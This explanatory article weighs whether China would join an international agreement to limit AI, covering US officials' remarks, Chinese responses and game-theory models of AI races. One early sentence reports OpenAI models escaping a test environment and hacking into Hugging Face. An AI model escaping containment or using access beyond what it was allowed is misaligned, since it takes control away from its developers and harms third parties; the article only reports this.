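# Would China join an international agreement to regulate AI?

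## What exactly is the claim that China would not join?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit several countries to common rules on how companies and governments build or use the technology. Campaigners, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed such agreements, ranging from an emergency hotline between governments to a treaty that halts work on the most powerful systems. The standard objection in Washington is that China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat, and that any country that limited its own AI work would let China take the lead.

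Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, stated the objection at a Breitbart News event on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* gives slightly different wording ("We can't pause on AI. China won't pause"). Bessent added that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He also manages the administration's AI relationship with Beijing, which gives his remarks more weight. Five days later, when reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he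 wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to an Associated Press story that appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

### Why anyone wants international rules

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds such models, lists the main dangers as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption (essay of 12 September, quoted in NDTV's *Pause AI*, 2026). Loss of control means that a system does things its makers did not intend and cannot stop. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

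Many people who want a treaty worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most intellectual work. But since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an American statement about SI may refer only to today's chatbots.

A country can regulate its own laboratories perfectly and still be harmed by a system that escapes from a laboratory abroad, as Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026). Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that takes its time over safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts at pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the advance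 of frontier capabilities.

Some people doubt that competition constrains the companies as much as they claim. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied to Amodei and the other executives that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research who wants far more regulation than Sacks does, told the UN Security Council that the race "is the product of choices".

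Most governments could sign an AI treaty and change very little, because few of them have a frontier developer in their country. The United States and China do, and they are "really the only two countries that matter right now" in shaping AI's future, according to the notes for *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of the podcast Interesting Times with Ross Douthat. The episode's guest, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, thinks it is hard to call the situation a race, since the two countries want different things from AI. Even so, if a limit on frontier development left out either country, one of the two leading powers would be free to continue.

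### The argument, premise by premise

Bessent's sentence and Trump's are slogans, and each leaves a good deal unsaid. With the missing parts filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. China would refuse to join an agreement that limits advanced AI, or would join and then cheat.
2. China is close enough to the frontier to overtake anyone who slows down.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.
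4. Therefore other countries should not seek limits.

Premise 1 has plenty of support among people who study the region. Chang Jun Yan, of the S Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told the BBC that an AI deal between Washington and Beijing would be "next to impossible", as Common Dreams reports in *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. His reason, that AI is a core national security interest for each state, applies to the United States as much as to China. The premise also combines two separate predictions, one that China would refuse to join and another that it would join and then cheat. China's aims for AI, the rules it has already accepted and its behaviour in talks all bear on whether it would refuse. Its conduct under earlier treaties and the available means of verification, by which one party checks that another is keeping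 an agreement, bear on whether it would cheat.

For premise 2, the American officials need a lead large enough to be worth protecting but small enough to lose, which is possible only for some sizes of lead and some lengths of slowdown. In an older Effective Altruism Forum thread, DMMF questioned the common assumption that China will build human-level AI if the West does not. One commenter replied that China very likely could not do it in a year, but probably could if others left it alone for a century. The claim that China would overtake "anyone who slows down" is therefore incomplete until someone says how much they slow down and for how long.

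The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models, compute, and distillation are all relevant to the claim. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, counted in operations (FLOP) or in chips. American export controls aim to limit China's supply of compute by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as remote access to such chips. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its capability. Bessent told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. China's Commerce Ministry calls the American accusations groundless and says that many AI companies use the technique.

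Premise 3 compares the danger of racing with the danger of a Chinese lead, and officials usually describe only the second. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, and in September he told the House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Neither remark contains an estimate of the harm that racing itself might cause. A person can fear a Chinese lead and still think an agreement is worth seeking. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he wants the chip restrictions to stay, but in the same essay he argued for a slower pace and said that global pacing would need China's cooperation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI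 development*. The disagreement over premise 3 therefore depends on how likely a loss of control is, how bad Chinese dominance would be, and whether an agreement could reduce both dangers together.

The conclusion needs more than the premises supply, and the gap comes from an ambiguity in the word "pause".

### Pausing alone, agreeing, and cheating

In a unilateral pause, a country slows or stops frontier development regardless of what others do. Under a conditional agreement, each country accepts limits only if the others accept and keep them. Cheating is a separate danger that arises only after a country has signed. The most serious form is breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks the agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before the others can respond.

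People who argue about AI policy often confuse a negotiated pause with a unilateral one. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the confusion. A Supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, transparent and enforceable on both sides, and an Opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The Supporter explains again, gets the same reply, and eventually suggests better objections and answers them, but the Opponent takes up none of them. If China might not agree, America could still make the offer and prepare a framework for both governments to use after an alarming incident. If China might sign and not comply, each side could monitor the other's data centres. If a pause might throw away the benefits of AI, the two countries could settle in advance what would start and end it. Existing chatbots would keep running,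 because the pause would cover only the training of new models.

The Supporter also quotes the people critics accuse of wanting America to stop alone. Pause AI, the largest activist group in the field, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that he does not want any one country to stop research and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, describes company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

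Alexander's Opponent is a caricature, though, and the Supporter's claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is a little too strong. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). The bill he announced on 3 September, and unveiled later that month with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would freeze work on the most powerful systems until a new federal department is staffed and has written safety rules. As Scripps News describes the bill, the freeze would not depend on China doing the same. Sanders also wants action abroad. He has called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping, and his bill would direct the government to work against superintelligence everywhere. But Bessent spoke five days after Sanders announced the bill,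 and "the Chinese won't pause" is a relevant reply to an American freeze that comes first, though not to Pause AI or Krueger.

China could refuse to pause alone and still sign an agreement. A Chinese official could reverse Bessent's sentence with equal justification, saying that China can't pause because the Americans won't. Both statements could be true when the two governments signed a treaty, since a conditional agreement is meant to change what each can expect of the other. Whether the two would prefer mutual restraint to a race depends on their payoffs, which is a question for game theory and for evidence about their interests.

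If the proposal is conditional, the two halves of premise 1, that China would refuse and that it would cheat, differ greatly in force. If China refuses, no limits take effect and the United States is as free as before, although talks take time and China might demand concessions merely for taking part. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. Still, a likely refusal is a reason to expect little from an offer, and a fairly weak reason not to make one. Cheating is more serious because a country that keeps its word while the other secretly breaks it is in the same position as one that paused alone, and may not know it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest aspect of our situation" is what to do if China would not honour a slowdown.

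It is also unclear how far American policy depends on China's answer. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent dismissed a pause on the assumption that China would not engage, and says that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation or might change nothing. Trump's later statements favour the second possibility. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of SI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He attached no condition about China. If that is the settled position, American policy depends less on premise 1 than Bessent's "because" suggests.

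### Five kinds of agreement

Whether China would join depends on what it would be joining. Proposals fall roughly on a ladder, with the least demanding at the bottom:

1. **Shared principles.** Governments endorse common aims and take on no duty that anyone could enforce. An example is the Carolina Principles, which the United States introduced in September 2026 at a ministerial meeting of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China.
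2. **Notification of incidents.** Each side warns the other about serious AI accidents or attacks. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up such an incident channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
3. **Common testing standards.** Countries examine advanced models for dangerous capabilities by the same methods. Amodei proposed this to the UN Security Council in September.
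4. **Bans on particular uses.** Countries may build the models they like but may not put them to certain ends. In the same speech Amodei suggested a global ban on the use of AI to make biological weapons.
5. **Verified limits on training or compute.** Countries cap or halt the training of new frontier models, or the processing power that goes into it, and check one another. The mutual pause in Alexander's dialogue, with each side monitoring the other's data centres, is of this kind.

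The higher steps are harder for a government to accept, and cheating on them generally brings a larger gain. A state gains almost nothing by ignoring a declaration of principles, but it might achieve breakout by secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit. Bans on particular uses only partly fit this ordering, because a small hidden weapons programme could be harder to find than a large data centre.

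Bessent's remark was about a pause, the most demanding kind of agreement, and he has not treated it as a reason to avoid less demanding ones. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he said in New York on 10 November that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging practices falls short of setting a common standard, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from the same outlet, reports that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. Chang's "next to impossible" was similarly limited to cooperation in "taking things slower and more safely". Someone who agrees with him about verified limits could still expect China to use the incident channel.

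## When does it make strategic sense for a rival to agree?

A government that distrusts its rival may still agree to limit AI if it expects to do better under the limits than in a race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify when this is true. Nearly all of the game theory on AI agreements concerns verified limits on frontier AI development, where cheating offers the most gain.

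### One race, two possible games

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between racing and slowing down. If one races while the other slows, the racer wins and gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both slow, they share a later and safer technology worth 6 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 5 on average. But if either country races, there is also a chance c that somebody loses control of the technology, and the catastrophe leaves both at minus 20. The numbers are illustrative, but the conclusions depend only on their relative sizes.

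A country that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − c and minus 20 with probability c, which averages out at 10 − 30c. The same arithmetic fills in the other cells:

| A country's choice | Its payoff if the rival slows | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 6 | −20c |
| Race | 10 − 30c | 5 − 25c |

If c = 5%, a country whose rival slows gets 8.5 by racing and 6 by slowing. If the rival races, the country gets 3.75 by racing and minus 1 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 3.75 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed.

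At c = 20%, the same table becomes an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma). Racing against a rival that slows now pays only 4, less than the 6 from slowing too, so a country that trusts its rival to slow has no reason to race. But a country that slows while the other races gets minus 4, against 0 from racing. Each country therefore prefers to slow only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. The game changes from the earlier one to this one where 10 − 30c equals 6, at a c of about 13%.

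If a country believes its rival will slow with probability p, then at a danger level of c = 20%, slowing yields 10p − 4 on average and racing yields 4p, so slowing is better when p is above two thirds. This threshold falls as the danger rises, from about 89% at c = 15% to about 41% at c = 30%.

In this model, higher risk never makes a country slow down on its own, because 5 − 25c is larger than −20c for every c below 1. If the rival is racing anyway, both countries already face the catastrophe, and joining in at least gives a chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory of the AI race on this point. In Tan's model, the loser gets roughly nothing and a catastrophe hurts both players equally, so the harm drops out of the comparison between deploying now and waiting. A larger catastrophe therefore deters neither player, and it widens what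 Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good. Tan doesn't expect smaller disasters to serve as a warning either, since they leave the prize for winning intact.

This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause, but it has less force against a conditional agreement. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. A treaty is an attempt to move both countries into the left-hand column. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before a race begins and find, as Tan acknowledges, that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The cancellation also requires that a second racer add no danger. Suppose one racer brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and two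 racers, each cutting corners to beat the other, bring more than 36%. Then slowing is better than racing, even against a rival that never slows.

Writers disagree about which game the two countries are in mostly because they disagree about how much the catastrophe counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a payoff that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, because it treats domination by an opponent as an immediate threat and the loss of control as a future one. That payoff has no term for catastrophe, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma however dangerous the technology is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the view that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous, and concludes that the race is a trust dilemma. Neither paper can settle the question mathematically, because the answer depends on how much the two governments believe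 the catastrophe counts.

### Arguing a government out of the race

The most careful attempt to move governments from the first game to the second is by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They grant their opponents a good deal, including that AGI may come soon and that a country should look to its own interests. They then start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps:

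| | Race alone | Both refrain | Both race | Refrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as its supporters see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision rests on the number of different ways a race could end badly. A country might lose control of an AI system, face a preventive war started by the side that expected to lose, suffer from the misuse of an AI that follows instructions perfectly, or see nuclear deterrence break down as AI makes hidden missiles easier to find. Technical work on controlling AI would address only some of these dangers. A race also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of models, and it makes safety tests less useful, because a laboratory that would fall too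 far behind if it stopped is unlikely to act on a bad result.

The second revision lowers the prize to 3, because a country may need to be much more than one model ahead before it can impose its will on its competitors, and they can steal or distil a leading model. Racing alone then has the same payoff as refraining together. The third revision turns that tie into an assurance game by raising the value of mutual restraint, on the grounds that cooperation promises further benefits and that governments might verify and enforce what they sign. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend to the order of the payoffs and ignore their exact size, which is fair, but their argument depends most on this third revision, which also needs the most defending. Someone who says that China would cheat doubts that governments would be able to verify and enforce an agreement.

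Different beliefs about risk are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose that American officials put c at 20% and Chinese officials put it at 5%. By their own estimate, the Chinese are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race whatever the Americans do. The Americans would prefer to slow down if China did too, but if they know what the Chinese believe, they expect China to race. They would then get 0 by racing and minus 4 by holding back, so they race as well. If the estimates were reversed, the Americans would wreck the agreement. Both governments need to be worried, so what Chinese officials think of the danger matters as much as what American officials think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly concede this when they make cooperation depend on the leading countries coming to understand the risks.

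They also decline to say what a country should do if its opponent will race no matter what. They consider this case unrealistic, because no government is bound to race and because one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. But Bessent described this case when he said that the Chinese won't pause.

### What changes when the choice comes round again

Governments can revisit a limit every year, or with every new generation of chips, so a country tempted to cheat has to consider how its rival will respond. This can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

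Return to c = 5%, where cheating pays in a single round. Suppose both countries follow a simple rule: slow down as long as the other does, and race for ever once it has cheated. A cheat gets 8.5 instead of 6 in the first round, a gain of 2.5. In every later round it gets 3.75 instead of 6, a loss of 2.25. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the weight the country puts on the next period compared with the present one. At a weight of 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for nine tenths of the same payoff today. The weight is lower for an impatient government, and also for one that doubts there will be a next round. In this example restraint holds if the weight is at least 0.53. (The sum treats a catastrophe as a loss in one round, after which play goes on. If it ended the game, the required weight would drop a little, to about 0.49.)

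That calculation assumes that the other side notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the cheater collects 8.5 in each one before any punishment begins, and the required weight rises to at least 0.85. This means a payoff four periods away must still count for at least 53% as much as one today. So an agreement that would work between two fairly impatient governments with good inspectors could fail between more patient ones that detect cheating late.

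Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach similar results in a much richer model. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the best model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the basic model, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would want to abandon on its own. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. At high risk, pacing remains an equilibrium but all-out racing does not.

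When risk is intermediate, the threat of a future race is enough to keep both firms pacing, as long as each prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. A firm that secretly races during this lag keeps its lead even after its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a year of hidden racing yields a lead worth six months of full-speed work. If the lag is too long, intermediate risk no longer sustains pacing. The length of the lag doesn't change the outcome when risk is low, because firms race anyway, or when it is high, because they pace anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having outside evaluators work inside the companies. Their model describes profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between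 the United States and China.

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the victim can still punish, and many advocates of racing deny that it could. They think the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently, so the loser has no later round in which to respond with a race of its own. In the example, a country that can never be punished gets 8.5 in every round by cheating and 6 by keeping the agreement, so it will cheat however patient it is.

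The objection is logically correct, and its force depends on how likely a decisive lead is. Suppose that one round of cheating gives the cheat a 20% chance of a permanent lead. The weight needed to sustain restraint then rises from 0.53 to 0.66, and if the chance is above 47%, no weight is high enough. The doubts about total victory described above matter a great deal, because a country that gains only a modest lead by cheating can still expect its rival to respond. An agreement could set its limit well below the point at which a lead might become decisive, to give inspectors time to notice a breach, or the parties could threaten to sabotage a runaway project. None of this is needed if c is above 13%, because a country that shares that estimate and trusts its partner doesn't want to win alone.

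### When knowing more makes things worse

An early model of AI races suggests that information about a rival does not always help, even if early detection does. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster.

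In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, where differences in capability count for as much as differences in caution, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 67%. This is because a leading team that can see the runner-up gives up exactly as much safety as it must to stay in front, and all of it if the two are level. Teams that don't know the capabilities can't adjust their risks so precisely, and they keep some safety because they might win anyway.

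Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk far more than secrecy does. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for ignorant teams and from 67% to 42% for informed ones. Adding competitors generally raises the risk. With five ignorant teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Verification can support an agreement in a repeated game, even though the result on information in *Racing to the Precipice* seems to count against it. In that paper's model, teams choose once, have made no promises and cannot punish each other, so knowing about a rival helps them only in deciding how much safety to sacrifice. In a repeated game, it also helps them detect a broken promise. Inspectors who can confirm that a country is within its limits therefore do more good than inspectors who reveal how close it is to the lead. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make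 it harder to build trust, and that better coordination might let teams agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. Their model also assumes that no disaster is worse than losing to the most hated rival, so anyone who thinks extinction would be much worse than a Chinese or American victory will find it too pessimistic about restraint.

A harder difficulty is that the players are teams, while the parties to a treaty are governments. The United States has several frontier developers, and an agreement between Trump and Xi would remove none of them from the race unless each government could bind its own companies. A company's payoffs also differ from its country's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of what everyone else stood to lose. The United States could be in an assurance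 game with China while its companies were in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. But a government can change its companies' payoffs by fining them or closing their data centres, which the companies can't do to one another. Private firms make an agreement harder to carry out, but they also give governments a reason to want one.

### Does a close race favour a truce?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some of the best American systems at reasoning, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, concluded instead that the two countries should cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start might sensibly run, but two runners who start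 level should agree to call it off, since each has a large chance of dying and neither needs the money that badly. Likewise, two countries near parity should take the risk of permanent defeat seriously, and a truce that gives both of them powerful AI at about the same time spares them that risk.

They also raise the objection that, unlike in their analogy, an AI race has no finish line, and a larger lead may bring ever larger rewards if AI speeds up AI development. Such a race has what game theorists call momentum, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. They answer that momentum, too, is a reason to race hard when well ahead but a poor reason to race when level, because the first steps away from a tie are worth the least and the opponent can match them.

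In the worked model, the argument holds up well for the country that is ahead. Suppose the United States would win a mutual race four times in five instead of half the time. A race is then worth 8 − 28c to the United States, which prefers it to mutual restraint if c is below about 7%. In that case there is no dilemma, because the leader has nothing to gain from a deal. At parity, both countries prefer mutual restraint whatever c is. But Trump says the United States is ahead, and an American official who believes him can accept everything in the footrace analogy and still want to race.

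The country that is behind has different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard that each choose between a moratorium and racing towards superintelligence. If a racer wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between the two, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe victory. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

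Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how much the gap between the two countries matters. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, two evenly matched countries are each willing to keep a mutual pause once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Under the same assumptions, a front-runner whose lead is large enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike will keep a mutual pause however mild or severe a catastrophe would be. Above a ratio of about 1.35, it will pause even if the laggard races. The laggard, however, keeps the pause only above about 3.6. Between those two ratios, the front-runner pauses while the laggard ignores the safety rules and races in the hope of overtaking, which they call "Subversion". The worked example falls inside that range, with a ratio of 2 (minus 20 for a catastrophe against 10 for winning).

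This is the best theoretical support for the suspicion that China in particular would cheat, since American officials describe China as the laggard. But it applies only to a single choice with no inspections and no second round, and only if a sprint would give the laggard a real chance of catching up. Whether China has such a chance depends on chips and measured capability, which can't be determined from a payoff table. An agreement could also compensate the laggard for keeping its word and giving up its chance of victory, for example with a share in the benefits.

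Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two countries are evenly matched. This is compatible with the footrace because Goldstein and Salib compare a race with a truce that holds, whereas Roussel and colleagues take the rival's choice as fixed and ask whether a country would break the truce. An even race can make a truce more valuable to the leader and also harder for it to keep. Perhaps for that reason, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory rather than a pause, with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, each country would have less to fear from whatever the other built elsewhere. A government could accept this arrangement and refuse a limit on training, or the reverse.

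### Is "China won't" a self-fulfilling prophecy?

In practice, each country has to guess what the other's choices mean. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own defence look like threats to another, which responds in kind. A large data centre looks much the same from abroad whether its owner wants to dominate others or to avoid being dominated. American officials defend export controls as protection against a dangerous rival. A Chinese official may see them as an attempt to hold China back, and conclude that it needs its own chips and frontier models as soon as possible. American officials can then point to that effort as proof that China was racing all along. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before Trump and Xi met in Washington, describes two countries that each see the other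 as the problem.

Some therefore argue that the prediction "China won't" is self-fulfilling. If the United States and China each refuse to slow down only because they expect the other to refuse, their expectations cause the outcome they predict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country that races persuades its opponent that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is hopeless.

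The payoff model shows when the charge that "China won't" is a self-fulfilling prediction would be true. At c = 20%, if each government puts the other's chance of slowing below two thirds, both will race and both forecasts will come true. If each put that chance above two thirds, both would slow, and those forecasts would come true too. At c = 5% in a single round, each government would race even if it trusted the other completely, so "China won't" would be correct but not self-fulfilling. Anyone who makes the charge has to show that each government would slow down if it expected the other to, either because they are in the assurance game or because they are in a repeated game where trust has the same effect.

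There is only weak evidence that the United States rejects regulation because of China, since Trump's Shenzhen statement against global regulation did not depend on what China does. If he meant it, the United States has other reasons to refuse, and a Chinese official who expects the Americans to race is right. Evidence on whether China was racing was mixed even before the 2026 talks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in China's public rhetoric or known investments for the claim that it was racing to AGI. If he was right, American alarm was partly a response to a race that China had not entered. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute points to a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced. Because this is a company's plan,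 it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if offered a deal.

Even where the expectation of a race is self-fulfilling, governments can't change it just by announcing better intentions. At c = 20%, a country that secretly plans to race gets 4 if its rival slows and 0 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to slow, and will promise restraint just as an honest partner would. Actions are more informative when they would hurt a cheat more than an honest party. For example, a government that lets inspectors into its largest data centres before any treaty requires it loses some secrecy, but it would also have to abandon any secret plan to race.

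## Why do many expect China to refuse?

Most people who predict that China would refuse are thinking of the most demanding kind of agreement, one with verified limits on training or compute. Their reasons include China's position behind the United States in AI, its officials' suspicion of American motives, the way the Communist Party runs the country, and how easily an American election can undo an American promise.

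### The fear of staying behind

A country that is behind when a halt begins stays behind until it ends. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, as Wang (2026) notes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. A halt that froze today's ranking would put that goal out of reach.

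Whether an agreement would preserve the American lead depends on what it limits. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers are eight months behind. If every developer has to stop where it is, the gap stays the same. If both countries halve their pace, the gap in capability also stays the same, and the Chinese need sixteen months instead of eight to reach today's best American model. But if the agreement sets a common ceiling at the level of that model, the Chinese can carry on for eight months while the Americans wait, and the gap closes. Among limits on compute, an equal cap on the largest training run treats both countries alike, while a freeze on each country's stock of chips preserves whatever advantage the United States has in hardware.

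A shared limit on AI capabilities favors the country that is behind, because that country gives up only capabilities it doesn't yet have and the leader can't pull further ahead. An American president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" has more reason to dislike such a limit than Xi does.

That answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks Chinese leaders want supremacy and would see a draw as a defeat. It also doesn't solve the problem Roussel and colleagues identified. A country that is behind but has a real chance of overtaking is the one most tempted to accept a limit and then break it, so being behind is a better reason to expect cheating than refusal.

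### The "Cold War playbook"

Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 are good evidence of how Beijing receives an American call for restraint. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted slower AI development and continued export controls, and also wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

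The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, replied the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Chinese text appears in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Aiming at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). According to the editorial, Amodei wants to cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown.

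Global Times' summary is hostile, but it is based on what Amodei wrote. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his statement that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

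The editorial is less of a refusal than its headline suggests. It acknowledges that rapid progress in AI has created a danger of losing control, which it calls a problem for all humanity. It objects that Amodei would exclude China from global governance, and concludes that controlling the pace of AI without China would be pointless and make a loss of control more likely. Advocates of a conditional agreement mostly share this view, and so does Amodei. Still, a tabloid editorial doesn't commit the government to anything, and it is easy to ask to be included before anyone has set conditions for taking part.

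On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow frontier development, and about Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, replied that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He does not say whether frontier development should slow down in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*.

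Guo's word "fear-mongering" could refer to either the slowdown or the warning about China, because the reporter had raised them together. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports a rejection, which goes further than Guo did. Guo's answer is consistent with a rejection, but a government that wanted to keep the subject open before a summit ten days later might have said the same thing.

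China was suspicious of American motives before the essay appeared. In April, when a reporter asked about American accusations over AI laboratories' intellectual property, Guo demanded an end to "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote on 13 September that countries that lead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards, as The Business Times reports in *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*.

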